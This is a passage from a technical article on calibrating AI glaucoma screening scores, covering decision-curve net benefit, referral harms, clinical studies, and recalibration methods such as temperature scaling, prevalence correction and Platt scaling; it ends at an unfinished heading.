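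The network and threshold were the same in both datasets, and only the people, photographs and labels differed. A clinic that bought a new camera could in principle go from about a hundred false referrals to more than a thousand without changing any settings.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Which version is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false referral. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

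net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of people with glaucoma whom the programme refers, FP the number of healthy people it refers, and N the number it screens. The risk threshold t comes from the two harms, as in the previous section, so t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false referral divided by the harm of a missed case. At a threshold of 5% this is 1/19, and 19 false referrals cancel out one detected case:

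sensitive version: (282 − 1,455/19)/10,000 = 0.0205

specific version: (231 − 97/19)/10,000 = 0.0226

The two versions have equal net benefit at a referral threshold of about 3.6%. The specific version is better above that threshold, and the sensitive version is better below it. At 2%, where 49 false referrals cancel out the benefit of finding one case, the sensitive version has a net benefit of 0.0252, against 0.0229 for the specific version.

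Net benefit is measured in detected cases per person screened, so a net benefit of 0.0226 is worth as much as finding 226 cases among 10,000 people with no false referrals. The formula leaves out the burden of the test itself, which is small for a photograph. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a way to include it. The programme's organisers decide how many people they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If that number is 1,000, the specific version's net benefit falls from 0.0226 to 0.0216.

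A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually over the range that clinicians consider reasonable. It also shows the net benefit of referring no one and of referring everyone, two policies that need no photographs. Referring no one always has a net benefit of 0. In this population, referring everyone has a net benefit of 0.0102 at a 2% threshold and −0.0211 at 5%, and it crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues recommend a classifier if its curve is the highest across that range.

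For a classifier that outputs scores, t sets both the lowest score that leads to referral and the weight of a false referral at each point on the curve. Net benefit therefore depends on calibration, unlike the AUC. For example, dividing every score by 10 would make a programme with a 5% threshold refer only people whose original score was at least 50%.

### When using the scores is worse than ignoring them

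The network in the earlier example of prevalence shift has an AUC of 0.95 and is calibrated for a population in which half the eyes have glaucoma, but the prevalence in the programme that uses it is 3.5%. The table gives the net benefit in detected cases per 10,000 people.

| Risk threshold | Refer no one | Refer everyone | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 153 | 212 | 287 |
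| 5% | 0 | −158 | 72 | 248 |
| 10% | 0 | −722 | −99 | 209 |

At a 10% threshold, screening with the raw scores does more harm than not screening. The programme finds 344 of the 350 cases but also refers 3,990 healthy people, and at this threshold nine unnecessary referrals offset the benefit of finding one case. The net benefit of using the raw scores falls below zero at a threshold of about 7%. With corrected scores, the same network is clearly worth using at all three thresholds.

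Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives a rule for such cases. A classifier beats referring no one exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, and beats referring everyone exactly when disease prevalence among the people it does not refer is below the threshold. In the example, the PPV at a raw score of 0.10 is 8%, below the 10% needed to justify a referral. An evaluator can check both conditions from a two-by-two table alone.

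Scores that are too low can leave patients with glaucoma unexamined. Suppose the programme corrects the network's scores for its own 3.5% prevalence, and a hospital where 30% of patients have glaucoma then uses the network, unchanged, to decide who needs a full glaucoma examination. With a 5% threshold, the hospital would leave 6,824 of 10,000 patients unexamined, and 474 of them (7%) would have glaucoma. Examining everyone would have a higher net benefit, at 2,632 cases per 10,000 patients compared with 2,492 using the network.

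Van Calster and Vickers's *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015) found the same pattern more generally. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of AUC and disease prevalence, calculated each patient's true risk, and then distorted the risks by shifting or stretching their log odds. Every distortion lowered net benefit. Overestimated risks could make a model worse than treating no one at thresholds above the prevalence, and underestimated risks could make it worse than treating everyone at thresholds below the prevalence. Risks that were too extreme could do both. Risks that were not extreme enough reduced net benefit but never made a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The losses were smaller when the AUC was high and when the threshold was close to the prevalence.

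That last result is a problem for glaucoma screening, where overestimation is common and a threshold of 5% or 10% is above the disease's prevalence in most populations.

Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example from testicular cancer. A model developed on 150 Norwegian patients predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy contained only benign tissue. In 315 patients from Indiana, its AUC was still 0.77, but its calibration slope was 0.53. At thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than treating everyone, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than treating no one. After recalibration it was no longer worse than either, but the recalibration used the same Indiana patients, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be elsewhere.

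Scores can beat both simple policies and still lose most of the benefit the network could deliver. In the table, the raw scores lose 71% of it at a 5% threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* also counts this kind of loss as clinical harm. Hoessly shows that a model can be calibrated for a whole population and still do worse than one of the simple policies in part of that population.

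### Missed cases, needless visits and queues

A person whose glaucoma is missed is roughly where they would have been without screening. They may be slightly worse off if the reassuring result leads them to skip their next eye test. More than half of the people with glaucoma in the UK are already undiagnosed, according to the College of Optometrists' *The safety and effectiveness of glaucoma filtering services and shared care pathways* (2026).

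Repeated screening catches some of the missed cases, but fewer than a simple calculation suggests. If errors were independent between rounds, a second round with the specific version would leave only 16 of its 69 missed cases undetected. But the network will probably misclassify the same disc again unless the disease has progressed, and by then the patient has lost nerve fibres that do not grow back. Each round also produces new false referrals.

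For healthy people, a false referral means a hospital visit and some worry. Hospitals already see many such patients. The College of Optometrists reports that UK hospitals have historically discharged between 20% and 65% of people with suspected glaucoma after their first visit. *Rethinking UK Glaucoma Care* (The Ophthalmologist, 2026) reports that glaucoma accounts for about 20–25% of outpatient activity in hospital eye services, which have some of the longest waiting lists in the health service.

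Net benefit gives every false referral the same weight, so it doesn't account for waiting times. Suppose a hospital has 500 appointments a year for people from the screening programme. It would need about eight months to see the specific version's 328 referrals and three and a half years to see the sensitive version's 1,737. With the sensitive version, a person with glaucoma would wait 21 months on average if the hospital saw people in random order. Seeing the people with the highest scores first would shorten that wait, and this requires only that the scores rank people well. Some people also never attend. Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Care*, name incomplete referrals as one of the main limits on AI screening for glaucoma. If 40% of the people referred by the sensitive version stayed away, 169 of its 282 detected cases would reach a specialist.

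A cheap second check before referral can justify a lower threshold. The Association of Optometrists, which represents British optometrists, notes in *The truth about false positive referrals* that even a test with 98% sensitivity and specificity produces as many false referrals as true ones at a prevalence of 2%. It wants the health service to pay optometrists to repeat tests before they refer anyone. In one such scheme, 76% of people with suspected glaucoma did not need a hospital referral. The association's members would benefit from this funding, but its arithmetic is correct. If a repeat check cut the average harm of a false alarm to a third of its current level, a programme with a 5% threshold should lower it to about 1.7%. At that threshold the sensitive version is better, provided the check misses very few real cases.

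Some false referrals end in treatment, because a full examination can also mistake healthy people for glaucoma patients. If it did so for 2% of the healthy people referred, 29 people would be treated unnecessarily with the sensitive version and 2 with the specific version. Other people do have early glaucoma, but it is so mild and slow that they may start eye drops years before they need them, or without ever needing them.

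### Screening in Lisbon and in Australian general practices

The Lisbon study, published by Lima-Cabrita and colleagues in *The Lancet Primary Care* in 2026, is the best prospective evidence so far on how a preset threshold performs in primary care. They invited 1,038 people chosen at random from local screening registers, and 671 came. Among the 629 people in the accuracy analysis, 40 of whom had glaucoma, sensitivity was 78% and specificity was 95%.

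Scimex's press release, *AI could halve unnecessary glaucoma referrals*, compares the software with the study's specialists, who had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 91%. That works out to about 53 false referrals for the specialists and 27 for the software, so "halve" is fair. At a 5% risk threshold, the net benefit is 0.047 for the software and 0.043 for the specialists. But the software found only one more case than the specialists, and with 40 cases in total, the comparison of sensitivities is very uncertain.

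A standard decision curve drawn from MONA-GLC's raw scores would make the same system look worse than referring no one. At t = 0.73, each false referral would cancel out 2.7 detected cases, and the net benefit would be (31 − 27 × 2.7)/629, or about −0.07. But nobody in Lisbon thought a false referral was 2.7 times as bad as a missed case. For a system like this, an evaluator should either recalibrate the scores before drawing the curve or calculate net benefit at the actual cut-off, with a weight that reflects the harms.

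The results depend heavily on how common glaucoma was, and 6.4% of the participants analysed had it. Many participants had diabetes because the study used an existing programme for diabetic eye disease. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same elsewhere, testing 10,000 people would give these results.

| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False referrals | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
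| 6.4% | 499 | 141 | 468 | 52% |
| 2% | 156 | 44 | 490 | 24% |
| 1% | 78 | 22 | 495 | 14% |

The number of false referrals barely changes between the Lisbon sample and a population with 1% prevalence, but the number per case found rises from about one to more than six.

Screening might still be worth the money. Lima-Cabrita and colleagues modelled its costs and health effects over ten years, compared with standard care. At 1% prevalence, screening cost €1,725 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health), with a 76% probability of being cost-effective at a limit of €20,000. At 2% or higher, it saved money. These figures assume that the programme already has cameras and needs little new training. The Dutch model's estimate was €19,311, according to Eye News, but it assumed a new programme for everyone aged 50 to 75, with similar accuracy. In India, *Seizing the silent vision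 loss* found that no combination of age group, method and frequency was cost-effective, with or without AI. The cost of reaching people seems to matter at least as much as the software's accuracy.

In *Prospective pragmatic trial of automated retinal photography and AI glaucoma screening*, Jan, Joseph and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic camera and AI software on patients aged 50 or older in Australian general practices. Specificity was 94.6%, about the same as in Lisbon, but sensitivity was only 65.0% and the AUC was 0.80. The software could analyse photographs from only 277 of the 414 participants (67%).

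Unusable or missing photographs may do more harm than the classifier's errors. If glaucoma was equally common among people without a usable photograph and nobody followed them up, the system would detect about 43% of all cases (0.67 × 0.65). Referring all these people to a specialist would avoid missing their cases, but they make up a third of everyone who came to be photographed, and people with positive results would need referral too. Calibration makes no difference to people without a usable photograph because they have no scores.

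### How clinicians use a displayed score

The Australian system's report puts the patient in one of three risk categories, and the general practitioner decides whether to refer, according to the Centre for Eye Research Australia's *Innovative AI glaucoma screening tool recognised at Premier's Awards*. The categories prevent anyone from reading a score of 0.57 as a 57% chance of glaucoma, but "high risk" still means something different in each practice. With Lisbon's accuracy, it would mean a 52% chance of glaucoma in one place and 14% in another.

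Clinicians do not always follow AI advice. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists to decide whether patients needed to see a glaucoma specialist within three months, within a year, or not at all. The optometrists saw visual field and OCT results, not fundus photographs, and the correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had surgery. They were right in 50.8% of cases alone and 59.9% with AI advice. By design, the advice was right in 80% of the cases they saw, so they would have done much better by always accepting it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone did the cases without AI first.

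One version of the advice showed a points score on a scale with red, yellow and green regions. With it, optometrists overstated urgency less often than they did alone, but understated it just as often. The team set the boundaries between regions to maximise accuracy, which treats every error as equally bad. They did not vary the calibration of the advice, so the study cannot show how a misleading score would have affected the optometrists' judgements.

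In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence an AI displayed, though in a non-medical task. Participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the average confidence it displayed differed. Each group had 42 people.

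| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in either direction removed about 40% of the gain. Only 29% of people who saw figures that were too low, and 26% of those who saw figures that were too high, recognised that something was wrong.

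In a second experiment, the team told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice question. About three quarters recognised the problem, but their results did not improve significantly. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages and rejected more good advice. If clinicians react in the same way, a note in the manual that scores tend to run high is no substitute for correcting the scores. Doctors have training and more at stake than people guessing cities, so they may well react differently. But the scores in Lisbon were also further off, averaging 51 percentage points above the prevalence rather than ten.

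Even correct probabilities can confuse people. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes software that was calibrated because clinicians would read its scores. The software gives one probability that the eye has diabetic retinopathy and another that the photograph is good enough to grade. The paper acknowledges that the two may be difficult to interpret when shown together.

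### No direct measurement in glaucoma patients

No published study seems to have measured how miscalibration itself affects glaucoma patients. The evidence that it harms them comes from calculations, simulations, models for other diseases, and experiments such as the one with city photographs.

Existing decision curves for eye screening leave the effects of miscalibrated glaucoma scores unmeasured. In *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared their network with two commercial products for a hypothetical 100,000 people in urban and rural China, and theirs had the highest net benefit. Their image collection included 2,485 photographs of glaucoma, but the analysis covered only three other diseases. It also seems to have kept each product's sensitivity and specificity fixed across all thresholds. Curves drawn this way cannot detect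 miscalibration because they do not use each person's score.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have published the protocol for a randomised trial of AI screening for glaucoma in Chinese communities. Such a trial can show whether a screening programme as a whole is worthwhile, but it cannot isolate the effect of calibration unless both groups use the same network and only one group gets corrected scores.

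That experiment could show the difference in referrals with a hundred people in each group. In the earlier example with a 5% threshold, clinics would refer 56% of people using the raw scores and 12% using the corrected scores. Missed cases are much harder to study. Clinics would miss 3 people in 10,000 using the raw scores and 55 in 10,000 using the corrected scores, so a trial would need well over a thousand people in each group, all given a full examination whatever their score. An effect on eyesight would take years longer to appear.

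## Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration leaves the network as it is and fits a function that turns its scores into better probabilities. A clinic can do this for a commercial system without seeing its weights, provided it can export the scores. (It needs unrounded ones, because a score shown as exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit.) Four of the five common methods use the same formula,

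new logit = b × z + a

and differ in how they choose the two numbers. The fifth, isotonic regression, uses a series of steps instead.

| Method | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fitted, written as 1/T | 0 |
| Prevalence correction | 1 | Calculated from two prevalences |
| Intercept-only update | 1 | Fitted |
| Platt scaling | Fitted | Fitted |

As long as b is positive, these four methods keep the eyes in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. They also can't choose which people to refer any better than a well-chosen threshold on the raw scores. *A multi-architecture study of specificity refinement and false-positive mechanism analysis* (2026) found that temperature scaling and Platt scaling both amounted to moving the threshold for prostate MRI. But a clinic can read the corrected scores as risks, compare them with a threshold based on harms, and combine them with other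 information.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T:

new score = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer finds T by picking the value that gives the lowest mean cross-entropy on labelled photographs that the network did not see in training. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. If an overconfident network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, T = 2 corrects the scores completely.

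Temperature scaling divides each logit by a positive number, T, which does not change the logit's sign, so no score crosses 0.5. The method therefore cannot correct for a change in prevalence. In the earlier example, a network calibrated for equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes is used in a programme where 3.5% of people have glaucoma. With T = 1.71, its scores change as follows.

| Raw score | After T = 1.71 | Correct at 3.5% prevalence |
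|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.035 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.078 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.70 should fall to 0.078, but temperature scaling cannot bring it below 0.5. Any temperature that lowers this score also raises scores that start below 0.5, which should fall too.

Fitting the temperature T on local labels does not solve this. In the example, the logits of diseased and healthy people are mirror images of each other around zero, so the best-fitting T is exactly 1 at any prevalence. A clinic that fitted T on thousands of its own patients would end up with the scores it started with.

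The same limit applies to class balancing, which shifts the logits by a constant. *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings* describes a network for an eye disease of premature babies that was trained with a class-weighted loss and then temperature-scaled to make its outputs match true probabilities. Temperature scaling can correct the spread of such scores but not the constant shift caused by the weighting.

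McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, use the fact that temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. If the costs of the two errors guarantee that every threshold will lie below 0.5, they fit T only on images that score below 0.5, a set that does not change with T. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions. For one network, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the ECE for scores below 0.5 from 0.026 to 0.008, and their version lowered it to 0.006. However, their version gave a higher ECE for scores above 0.5, at 0.029 instead of 0.014. Glaucoma thresholds also correspond to low risks, but the method does not carry over directly to a network trained on balanced classes, because a low risk can correspond to a raw score above 0.5. In the earlier example with three bands, risks of 2% and 10% corresponded to raw scores of 0.36 and 0.75.

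Temperature scaling also works badly when classes overlap, according to *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023). Healthy and glaucomatous discs certainly overlap. A network that fits all its training labels gives extreme logits even to images that could belong to either class, so a single temperature has to correct both these images and the clear-cut ones. The proof is for a large number of classes, though a simulation with two classes showed the same trend. But the paper measures the distance from each image's true probabilities, which includes poor ranking as well as poor calibration, and no other function of the score could repair the ranking either.

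### Prevalence correction

The correction follows from the formula for prevalence shift derived earlier. In terms of logits, it is

new logit = z + ln(local prevalence odds) − ln(training prevalence odds)

If the local prevalence is 3.5% and the training prevalence was 50%, correcting for the difference means subtracting 3.32 from every logit. The method requires only the two prevalences, not labelled photographs from the new site. It doesn't change the calibration slope.

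The training prevalence in the formula has to be the effective prevalence, which reflects any class weighting or resampling. If 20% of the training eyes had glaucoma and the loss gave each of them four times the weight of a healthy eye, the effective odds were 4 × 0.20/0.80 = 1, and the effective prevalence was 50%. Entering 20% instead would mean subtracting 1.93 rather than 3.32, which would leave everyone's odds four times too high. Buyers should therefore ask the developer about class weights and sampling as well as the dataset's composition.

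An overconfident network needs temperature scaling before the prevalence correction. Suppose T = 1.71 is the right temperature on data like the training data. Temperature scaling then lowers a score of 0.70 to 0.62, and the prevalence correction lowers it to 0.056. In the opposite order, dividing by T would also shrink the prevalence correction, and the result would be 0.19.

The prevalence correction fails when more than the prevalence has changed. If a new camera raises every logit by 0.8, the odds remain 2.2 times too high even after a perfect prevalence correction. If the disease is milder than at the training clinic, the error that remains after correction will vary with the score.

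### Estimating the local prevalence

The most reliable estimate of prevalence comes from giving a full examination to a random sample of the people screened. Using only referred people would greatly overestimate it. A sample of 200 with 7 cases gives an estimate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 7.0%. With 1,000 people and 35 cases, the interval is 2.5% to 4.8%.

A programme can learn more from the same number of examinations by sampling people according to their scores. Suppose it examines 100 random people from each of the three bands in the earlier example, which contain 79%, 13% and 7% of everyone screened. To estimate prevalence, it multiplies the frequency of glaucoma in each band by the band's share of everyone screened and adds up the results. These 300 examinations are about as informative as 800 in a simple random sample, because they should find about 40 cases instead of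 10. The estimate depends heavily on the lowest band, where a single case among the 100 adds 0.8 percentage points. If the programme also uses these people to fit a recalibration, it has to weight each person by the number of people they represent.

Without any labels, a programme can start from a published survey of a similar population, adjusted for age. It can also work backwards from the share of people the network flags:

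prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is one minus the specificity. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same as on the developer's data. If they are 75% and 95%, and 7.5% of people are flagged, the estimated prevalence is 3.5%. But if the specificity at the new site is really 93%, the network flags 9.4%, and the estimate rises to about 6%.

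Image shift can make this estimate badly wrong. The combined system that Sourav and colleagues built had a sensitivity of 0.933 and a specificity of 0.927 on their own test photographs. On REFUGE, it flagged 500 of 800 photographs. The formula gives a prevalence of (0.625 − 0.073)/(0.933 − 0.073), or 64%, but only 10% of the photographs showed glaucoma.

Another label-free method, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects all the scores for it, takes the mean of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats this until the estimate stabilises. It uses the scores themselves instead of the share flagged, so it also depends on good calibration on the original data. Sourav and colleagues tried EM alone, EM after a recalibration on their own data, and a version of the flagging formula for several classes. On RFMiD, a public dataset with several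 eye diseases, these corrections made some single networks more accurate, one by 8.5 percentage points, but generally made the combined systems less accurate. The team concluded that such correction is "not a dependable remedy". They judged it by accuracy across several diseases and did not report its effect on the calibration of glaucoma scores.

A prevalence estimate does not have to be very precise to be useful. The table shows the results for 10,000 people at a 5% risk threshold when the true prevalence is 3.5% but the programme corrects for a different figure. The network is the one from the earlier examples (AUC 0.95), and net benefit is in detected cases per 10,000 people.

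| Assumed prevalence | Actual risk at the threshold | Healthy people referred | Cases missed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 0.19% | 5,220 | 3 | 72 |
| 30% | 0.44% | 3,829 | 7 | 142 |
| 7% | 2.5% | 1,509 | 33 | 238 |
| 3.5% (correct) | 5% | 896 | 55 | 248 |
| 1.75% | 9.7% | 499 | 85 | 239 |

A prevalence estimate that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction reduces the net benefit by about 4%, while making no correction reduces it by 71%. The number of referrals is much more sensitive to this error, so a clinic with few appointments has more reason to get the prevalence right. A wrong estimate also matters to anyone who reads the score itself. If the programme wrongly assumes a prevalence of 7%, it tells a patient whose risk is 5% that the risk is about 10%.

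### Intercept-only update

This method also adds one constant to every logit, but the evaluator estimates the constant from a sample of local people whose glaucoma status is known. The evaluator chooses the value that makes the mean corrected score in the sample equal to the observed frequency of glaucoma. This value is the calibration intercept described in the section on checking calibration.

The evaluator can fit the intercept without knowing the training prevalence or the cause of the error. If prevalence and a new camera have each shifted the logits by a constant, the fitted intercept corrects for both shifts. The slope stays the same, so scores that were too extreme remain too extreme.

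### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits both the slope and the constant, which makes it an ordinary logistic regression of the diagnosis on the logit. It can correct for prevalence and overconfidence in one step. Fitting it to the invented test set of 1,000 eyes from the section on checking calibration gives the formula 1.46z − 1.63. The table compares it with the other two methods fitted on the same eyes.

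| Raw score | Observed frequency | Temperature scaling (T = 0.60) | Intercept-only update | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The ECE falls from 0.134 to 0.079 with temperature scaling, 0.030 with the intercept-only update and 0.007 with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling improves the average because most eyes have low scores, which move closer to the truth. But it makes the scores of 0.7 and 0.9 less accurate, and eyes with those scores are the most likely to be referred.

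The slope and constant fitted by Platt scaling are right for the prevalence in the sample used to fit them. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026) fitted their recalibration on patients of whom 26% had cancer and tested it on others of whom 48% did. If prevalence had been the only difference between the groups, a correct score of 0.26 in the first should have become 0.48 in the second. Platt scaling on the developer's data therefore does not remove the need to correct scores at the clinic.

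Platt scaling also fails if the correction needed is not a straight line in log odds. G-RISK's calibration curves were nearly flat up to a score of about 0.6 and then rose, and no single slope and constant can fit both parts well.

The number of cases limits how precisely a clinic can fit either method. The next table gives approximate 95% margins for the example network at a prevalence of 3.5%.

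| People with a known diagnosis | Expected cases | Intercept-only update: odds correct within a factor of | Platt scaling: slope correct within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 | 2.6 | ±0.53 |
| 500 | 18 | 1.8 | ±0.34 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 1.5 | ±0.24 |
| 2,000 | 70 | 1.4 | ±0.17 |

With 500 people, fitting the slope will probably add more error than it removes unless the true slope differs from 1 by more than about 0.17. A clinic with few labels and no sign that the slope is far from 1 should fit only the intercept. Slopes as low as the 0.3 in part of the Duke data are worth correcting even with a small sample.

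### Isotonic regression

The evaluator can also correct the scores with the isotonic curve from the section on checking calibration, by replacing each eye's score with the height of the curve at that score. Suppose three groups of 100 eyes, in order of increasing score, contain 4, 10 and 7 cases. The third group has a lower frequency than the second, so the method merges them and gives all 200 eyes a probability of 17/200, or 8.5%. It keeps merging neighbouring groups in this way until no group has a lower frequency than the one before it.

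The fitted curve can take any rising shape, including G-RISK's. In the 1,000-eye example it reproduces the observed frequencies, so its ECE on those eyes is zero. This doesn't show how well calibrated the scores will be for new patients, because the method also reproduces chance variation in the sample.

Small samples make the corrected probabilities especially unreliable at the ends of the scale. Everyone who scores below the lowest-scoring glaucoma case gets a probability of exactly 0. With 35 cases in a sample of 1,000, this would typically include about 60% of the healthy people in the example. Their actual risk is below 0.5%, so most referral decisions would not change. But a programme that combines the score with genetic risk multiplies the odds, so zero odds stay at zero whatever the patient's family history or genes. At the other end, a few diseased eyes with the highest scores are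 enough to produce a probability of 1.

*A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis* compared three methods on microscope slides, about 94% of which showed the parasite.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.089 | 0.983 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.983 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
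| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.983 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.978 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

Temperature scaling moved no slide's probability across 0.5 and raised the ECE. Isotonic regression had the best calibration but lost a little AUC because it gave some slides with different scores the same probability. Platt scaling gave every slide a probability above 0.5, so a clinic has to choose its threshold again after recalibrating. The specificities mean little because the published rates imply only nine uninfected slides.

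### Studies of retinal photographs

No published study seems to have recalibrated a glaucoma network at a new site and measured its calibration before and after. Alhasson and colleagues concluded that none of their six models was suitable for a new site without local validation or recalibration, but they did not recalibrate them on data from the new datasets, so the possible gain is unknown. Sourav and colleagues had already applied temperature scaling to the RETFound network that flagged about 662 of the 720 healthy eyes in REFUGE. The scaling could not have changed that number, because they labelled each eye "glaucoma" or "healthy" according to which was more probable, and temperature scaling does not change which is more probable.

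In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a network on eight categories, including glaucoma, using a loss that is designed for rare diseases and pushes scores upwards. They fitted Platt scaling separately for each category on 500 patients and tested it on 500 others from the same dataset. The mean ECE over the eight categories fell from 0.275 to 0.029, which shows that Platt scaling can correct the miscalibration such a loss causes. The result is weak evidence about glaucoma, because at the dataset's rate of 6% only about 30 of the test patients would have had it. The study also did not test the scaling at a different site. The team limited the constant to values between −2.5 and 1.0, so the same settings would not allow the correction of −3.3 that the screening example needs.

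The other evidence comes from diabetic retinopathy, which graders also diagnose from fundus photographs. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of three pretrained networks, whose weights they kept fixed. They trained the classifiers and fitted the temperatures on photographs from India, then tested the classifiers on photographs from France. In the Indian data, 40.6% of people had disease that needed referral, compared with 26.2% in the French data. ECE here compares confidence with accuracy.

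| Network | Temperature | ECE in India | ECE in France | AUC in India | AUC in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 1.11 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.985 | 0.915 |
| RETFound | 1.02 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 0.984 | 0.697 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.28 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.981 | 0.745 |

All three models were well calibrated on the developer's data from India even before temperature scaling, so the fitted temperatures were close to 1 and hardly changed the scores. This calibration did not carry over to France, where confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most bins. Applying the temperatures from India changed the French ECE by no more than 0.014 and slightly worsened it for RETFound.

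Poyrazer and colleagues did not try a prevalence correction. If the scores had been right in India and only prevalence had changed, the correction would have cut every patient's predicted odds of glaucoma by about half. That might have helped MedSigLIP, the only one of the three models that still ranked the French photographs well. RETFound had the lowest ECE in France, but its Brier score of 0.185 was barely better than the 0.193 from using the local prevalence as the score for every photograph. Recalibrating it would produce well-calibrated scores with little information about individual patients.

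Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *CalibCause*, tested what the added constant contributes by comparing temperature scaling with vector scaling, which extends Platt scaling to several classes by giving each class its own slope and constant. Their networks sort photographs into five grades of diabetic retinopathy. On test photographs from the same three sources as the training data, the ECE of five networks was 0.17 to 0.27 without correction, 0.055 to 0.149 after temperature scaling and 0.025 to 0.036 after vector scaling. The training loss gave rarer grades more weight, which probably explains why a temperature alone was not enough.

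They also trained networks on two of the sources and tested them on the third. For one source, they used 200 labelled local photographs to reset the boundaries between the grades. Agreement with the graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.533 to 0.621 for one version of their network and from 0.524 to 0.597 for another. A standard network gained only 0.018, which is less than the variation between samples of 200. So a small local sample can recover part of the loss, though not for every network. This method corrected the thresholds, and the study does not report calibration at the new source after any recalibration. A glaucoma screening programme would also learn less from 200 people, because only about seven of them would have the disease.

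### Prevalence correction at another hospital

The best test of prevalence correction uses electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) examines a published network with twelve outputs, eleven for specific heart conditions and one for having any of them. The diagnoses came from heart ultrasound. On the network's own test set, its mean scores for the eleven conditions ranged from 0.26 to 0.40, although the conditions occurred in only 0.4% to 19.5% of recordings. This gap looks like the effect of balanced training.

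The team added the log odds of each condition's prevalence in the training data to that condition's logit. This is the prevalence correction for an effective training prevalence of 50%, with the actual training prevalence used in place of the local one. On the network's own test set, the absolute difference between mean score and prevalence, averaged over the twelve outputs, fell from 0.251 to 0.014.

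That figure does not involve a new site, but the study also tested the correction on 45,878 patients at a hospital in another city. The correction used no diagnoses from that hospital and reduced the same difference from 0.27 to 0.02. Before the correction, the scores for all eleven conditions were less accurate, by the Brier score, than giving every patient the local prevalence of the condition. Afterwards, ten of the eleven were more accurate.

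The correction worked less well where the new hospital differed from the training data. The mean corrected score for fluid around the heart was 2.2%, but only 0.6% of patients had the condition. For weakness of the right side of the heart, the mean corrected score was about 11% and the prevalence was 5.8%. Using the actual local prevalence would probably have removed much of this error. The correction also left the slopes almost unchanged, including one of 0.56. Platt scaling on local patients fixed both problems and was better for most outputs, but usually only slightly. It was fitted to tens of thousands of local diagnoses, far more than a glaucoma clinic could collect.

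For glaucoma, this result supports correcting for prevalence first where labels are scarce. It does not show that the correction would still work after a change of fundus camera, which can alter a photograph more than a change of hospital alters an electrocardiogram.

### Choosing a method

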